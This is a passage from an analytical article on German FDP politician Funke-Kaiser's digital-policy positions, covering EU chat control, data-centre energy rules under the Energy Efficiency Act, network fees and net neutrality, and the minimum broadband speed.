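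The digital ministry's blocked encryption bill would have required messenger and cloud services to offer end-to-end encryption as standard. Even if it had passed, it would have given limited protection against an EU regulation on scanning, because EU law takes precedence over German law. The FDP therefore still had to win the argument in Brussels.

The clearest record of Funke-Kaiser's own view dates from June 2024, when the Belgian presidency of the Council wanted a vote on a compromise. Under it, users who refused scanning would no longer be able to send pictures or videos. In a letter, thirty-six members of the European Parliament and the Bundestag urged the member states to reject the plan. Funke-Kaiser was one of the letter's initiators, according to the FDP's *Wir werden der Chatkontrolle nicht zustimmen* (2024), and on 20 June he announced further liberal signatories, including Marie-Agnes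 Strack-Zimmermann and Johannes Vogel.

The signatories considered the scanning incompatible with European fundamental rights and asked for more police resources and better police coordination. Funke-Kaiser said chat control would not make children safer and would end private communication over messaging apps as people knew it.

The second half of that statement is more convincing than the first. Scanning for known images does find abuse material, and some of it may lead investigators to children who need help. He could have argued that this benefit was too small to justify searching everyone's messages, or that offenders would move to other services. Instead, he claimed that there was no benefit, which let him avoid weighing it against the loss of privacy.

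The presidency took the vote off the agenda that day because it lacked a majority. Buschmann credited the opponents' efforts. Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, later noted that Faeser also distanced herself from the Council's version in 2024.

In December 2024, after the FDP had left the government, Germany abstained on another attempt. The FDP politician Moritz Körner complained in the party's *Chatkontrolle kommt nicht* that, for the first time, Germany had not voted against it. The change mattered less than he suggested, because the Council needs a qualified majority in favour and an abstention therefore counts the same as a no, though it sends a softer signal to the other governments.

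### The child-protection case and the state of the talks

Supporters of scanning emphasise the victims, whose abuse in a sense continues each time someone shares the images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks down such material, argued in 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. Child rights groups want a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming, because searching for known images comes too late for a child whom an abuser is just starting to approach. Spain's representative in the EU talks pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok, although this example supports searching large platforms more than searching private chats. The Commission said legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching throughout the EU.

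The proposal has changed a great deal since Funke-Kaiser's letter. On 26 November 2025, the member states agreed on a new negotiating position that dropped the explicit duty to scan, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Negotiators have also provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the regulation, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net, 2026). If the final text keeps this exclusion, opponents like him will have won their most important demand.

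The remaining dispute is about messages without such encryption. Under an interim EU law adopted in July 2026, companies may scan these voluntarily until 3 April 2028. At least nine governments want a permanent law to cover known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament would allow only targeted searches for known material, with prior approval. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of political talks ended in September without agreement on private chats.

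Nearly 600 scientists have since urged the EU to give up untargeted scanning, as former Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer reported before a meeting of member states' ambassadors on 2 December (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

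## Internet fees, data centres and broadband

Funke-Kaiser's work on digital policy also covered broadband networks and data centres. The FDP's preference for light rules, which shaped its position on AI companies, led to less predictable positions on this infrastructure. The party wanted looser energy limits for data centres, but it opposed a charge that large telecom operators wanted and accepted a legal minimum internet speed that the industry disliked. Funke-Kaiser made fewer statements of his own on these matters than on chat control, so much of the record consists of positions taken by his parliamentary group and the FDP-led digital ministry.

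### Energy rules for data centres

Computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and a data centre uses additional electricity to remove that heat. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total consumption divided by what the computers use. If the computers draw 10 megawatts, a centre with a PUE of 1.5 needs 15 megawatts, and one with a PUE of 1.2 needs 12. Over a year the difference is about 26 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 8,000 German households use.

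The Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 set Germany's first legal efficiency standards for data centres. Centres that open from July 2026 must reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 within two years. Older ones must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Centres that open from July 2026 must also pass on 10 percent of their energy for reuse, usually as heating, and those that open from July 2028 must pass on 20 percent. Operators must cover half of their electricity from renewable sources from 2024 and all of it from 2027.

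The government initially proposed stricter figures. The economics ministry's first draft, from autumn 2022, would have required new data centres to reuse 30 percent of their energy. The bill that reached the Bundestag covered centres with a connected load of 200 kilowatts or more, and the coalition groups raised this threshold to 300 kilowatts. LobbyControl, a group that monitors lobbying, says less than 1 percent of German data centres are above that threshold. These are the largest, so they use a much bigger share of the electricity.

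LobbyControl blames pressure from the FDP for what it considers a massive dilution of the act. During the dispute, a netzpolitik.org commentary had also accused the party of torpedoing climate rules for data centres, after already preventing a motorway speed limit and holding up the switch to cleaner heating. The commentary included a photograph of Funke-Kaiser with a caption mocking his *bürokratiearm* ("low-bureaucracy") climate policy. The word fits his complaints about bureaucracy in the AI Act debate, but it is unclear from the caption which of the limits he wanted to change.

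The detailed case for looser rules came from industry. The German internet industry association eco called the section on data centres an existential threat to new buildings and to smaller companies' existing centres. It considered some requirements technically impossible and complained that the bill did not make clear how far operators would have to build where heating networks already existed. The last objection has some merit, because waste heat from computers is lukewarm and usually needs a heat pump, a nearby network and customers who want it even in summer. The final act allows for this by exempting data centres if, for instance, the local heating network's operator declines their heat at cost price.

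Both sides cited the same figure, that data centres use 3 percent of Germany's electricity. *Energieeffizienz von Rechenzentren zukunftsfähig gestalten* (2023), by the industry association Bitkom, added that this was only 0.6 percent of the country's energy use, while netzpolitik.org saw the 3 percent as a reason to be strict. Some in the industry agreed. DENEFF (2023), a business association for energy efficiency, cited support for the draft from the SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure.

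The first data from the act's public register came out in August 2026. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) reports that a good third of the centres already meet the future PUE limits, while another third of those listed individually are above 1.5. The limits are evidently achievable, which weakens the industry's claim that meeting them is impossible. Existing centres reuse just under 3 percent of their energy, however. Burtscher concludes that the state must oblige operators to hand over their waste heat, but eco could take the same figure as a sign that there is nowhere to send it.

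The sample is small, and operators with good figures have more reason to publish them. Burtscher estimates that 2,000 centres are obliged to report, but only 319 did so under their own names and 166 anonymously. His estimate includes centres from 100 kilowatts upwards, well below the act's threshold, so fewer operators may have ignored the law than he suggests.

The current CDU/CSU-SPD government wants to relax the rules again. Its cabinet agreed on 24 June 2026 to give operators more time, which the opposition called a step back (Tageblatt, *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren*, 2026). The deadline for buying only renewable electricity would move from 2027 to 2030 (*Kritik an geplanter Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes*, 2026).

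AlgorithmWatch (2026) objected to another change in the April draft, which would judge new data centres by their design PUE, calculated by engineers before opening, instead of the PUE measured in operation. A half-empty centre often does worse than planned because some of its cooling and power equipment runs however little the computers are used. Under the new rule, its operator would have less reason to fix that.

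The Bundesregierung called its bill urgent in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) because Germany had missed the deadline for an EU directive and risked fines. The missed deadline and the risk of fines explain the bill's urgency better than they explain its looser limits. The government also aimed to bring the German act back to what EU law requires, as Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* before an expert hearing in October at which environmental groups and industry disagreed.

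Bitkom (2026) still found the bill too impractical and asked for further changes. In October, Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass the weaker act in November. The law has been moving towards what the FDP wanted in 2023. The government plans to more than double German data centre capacity by 2030, from about two gigawatts to more than four. Burtscher cites a forecast that the centres' electricity use will reach 80 terawatt-hours by 2045, about four times today's level.

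### Network fees

Net neutrality means an internet provider treats all traffic alike, whoever sends it. Under an EU regulation that has applied since 2016, a provider may not, for example, slow down Netflix to make its own television service look better. Providers get most of their income from customers' subscriptions. The large European operators have argued since at least 2012 that the biggest senders of traffic should pay too, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2023), the German parliament's research service.

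Operators call this a "fair share". They argue that a handful of platforms cause much of the traffic and should therefore help pay for the networks that carry it. BREKO (2025), an association of fibre companies, added that telecom operators face regulation and strong competition, while the big technology companies often control access to their own markets. It thought extra money could speed up fibre construction if it was earmarked for that purpose and competition stayed fair. These conditions are important because a fee based on traffic would bring the most money to the operators with the most customers, above all Deutsche Telekom, and without earmarking they could spend it on anything.

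The FDP-Bundestagsfraktion (2023) rejected such fees in a position paper that March. In the title, the group warned against a double burden on consumers, who already pay for their connection and would pay again if streaming services passed the fee on. The group also expected fees to damage net neutrality and distort the market. netzpolitik.org published a copy and filed its report under Funke-Kaiser's name. As with the group's AI paper of that January, it is unclear how much he contributed.

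The double burden isn't a decisive objection by itself, since many businesses charge two groups, as newspapers charge readers and advertisers. The operators' bargaining position is a stronger reason for caution, because a service can reach a household only through that household's provider. If the provider had a right to charge for access, no competitor could offer the service a lower price.

The FDP paper discussed South Korea, where the rules on contributing to network costs cover platforms with at least a million users or about one percent of traffic. Small services can still bear the cost of such fees, despite thresholds meant to spare them, because many rent capacity from cloud companies that would have to pay and can pass the cost on. Amazon's video platform Twitch closed its Korean service in February 2024 and blamed network fees ten times as high as in most other countries.

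The dispute returned with the Digital Networks Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026 to replace much of EU telecoms law. The act would absorb the net neutrality regulation and add a mechanism for cooperation between networks and services, according to Telecompaper's *Netnod signs joint statement warning of risks*. Netnod, a Swedish company that runs points where networks exchange traffic, feared this would upset a system that works well. Aliperto (2026) counted 41 signatories against some of the measures, led by the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Internet Society and epicenter.works, in *Dna, le associazioni dei consumatori*. But the mobile operators' association GSMA wanted the EU to drop more of its net neutrality rules, according to Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act*.

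By the autumn, the argument was about whether the Digital Networks Act would introduce fees indirectly. In *Hidden ‘Network Fee’ Backdoors in EU Digital Networks Act Exposed* (Peters, 2026), CCIA, an association of technology companies, warned of hidden routes to mandatory payments. Four weeks later, in *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*, Stecher (2026) accused Michał Kobosko, the European Parliament's lead member on the proposal, of writing the fees into his draft report.

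Her article appeared on the blog of CCIA, whose members include companies that would have to pay, so her reading of his text is that of an interested party. If her reading is right, the change would be awkward for the FDP, because Kobosko entered the Parliament in 2024 as a member of Renew, the liberal group in which the FDP's members sit. heise online (2026) reported that the Parliament was still working out its negotiating position in late October.

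### The right to a minimum connection

Everyone in Germany has had a legal right to a basic internet connection since 1 December 2021. If no company offers one, the Federal Network Agency can oblige a provider to supply it. An ordinance sets the minimum speed. The Digital Committee had more power than usual over this ordinance because it had to consent to the first version and every later change, as the chair pointed out at a 2022 Bundestag hearing. Funke-Kaiser and his colleagues on the committee could therefore reject a minimum speed they considered too low.

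The ordinance of June 2022 set minimum speeds of 10 megabits per second for downloads and 1.7 for uploads. At that upload speed, sending a one-gigabyte file takes well over an hour. Members of the committee had asked for a more ambitious standard before the ordinance took effect, and netzpolitik.org listed its article on their demands under Funke-Kaiser's name.

In a joint paper, by contrast, VATM (2022) and other network operators' associations called for looser limits on latency, the delay before data arrives, so that radio links could qualify. Their practical argument was reasonable, because a radio link can reach an isolated farm long before anyone lays fibre. But a long delay makes video calls tiresome even when the speed is sufficient.

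The method also contributed to the low starting figure. The law required the agency to consider the speeds that at least 80 percent of consumers actually used, so households that choose to keep an old, cheap contract hold down the minimum for people who can't get anything better. Three years later, the consumer federation vzbv's *Den zahlosen Tiger zum scharfen Schwert machen durch effektiveren Kundenschutz im Telekommunikationsgesetz* (2025) still called for parliament to correct the calculation.

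In 2022 the government promised the Bundesrat that it would raise the speeds in mid-2023. The digital ministry then insisted on an evaluation and expert reports first, according to heise online's *Right to "fast" internet*. Funke-Kaiser's own party ran the ministry that caused this delay. The coalition groups agreed to an increase in June 2024, and the committee approved it in July. The new minimum of 15 megabits per second for downloads and 5 for uploads has applied since around the turn of the year. It cuts the time for that one-gigabyte file to less than half an hour.

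The CDU/CSU had asked for higher speeds, but only the Left voted with it. The FDP thus supported a faster minimum than in 2022 but not the higher speeds the CDU/CSU wanted. Bitkom (2024) opposed even the smaller increase, arguing that the government should remove obstacles to construction instead of placing new duties on operators, who were investing about 50 billion euros in fibre by 2025.

In a Bundestag debate on network expansion that October, summarised in the Bundestag's *Regierung will Rahmenbedingungen für TK-Netzausbau verbessern*, Funke-Kaiser said the coalition had made progress despite the "heap of rubble" it had taken over from the CDU/CSU. He called Germany's leading position in Europe on 5G coverage a clear success of the government, but wanted the pace to increase further. Nadine Schön of the CDU replied that the digital minister was living in wonderland. 5G coverage is also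 a weak measure of what the legal right was meant to achieve, since the national figure can be high while the remaining badly connected houses see no improvement.

The agency initially estimated that up to 330,000 households might lack an adequate connection. Between June 2022 and February 2024 it received 5,581 submissions and officially found a shortfall in 29 cases. In May 2024 it obliged a provider to connect a household for the first time. Speakers in the committee complained that July about how long the procedure took. A quicker decision would probably have helped most applicants more than an extra five megabits per second.
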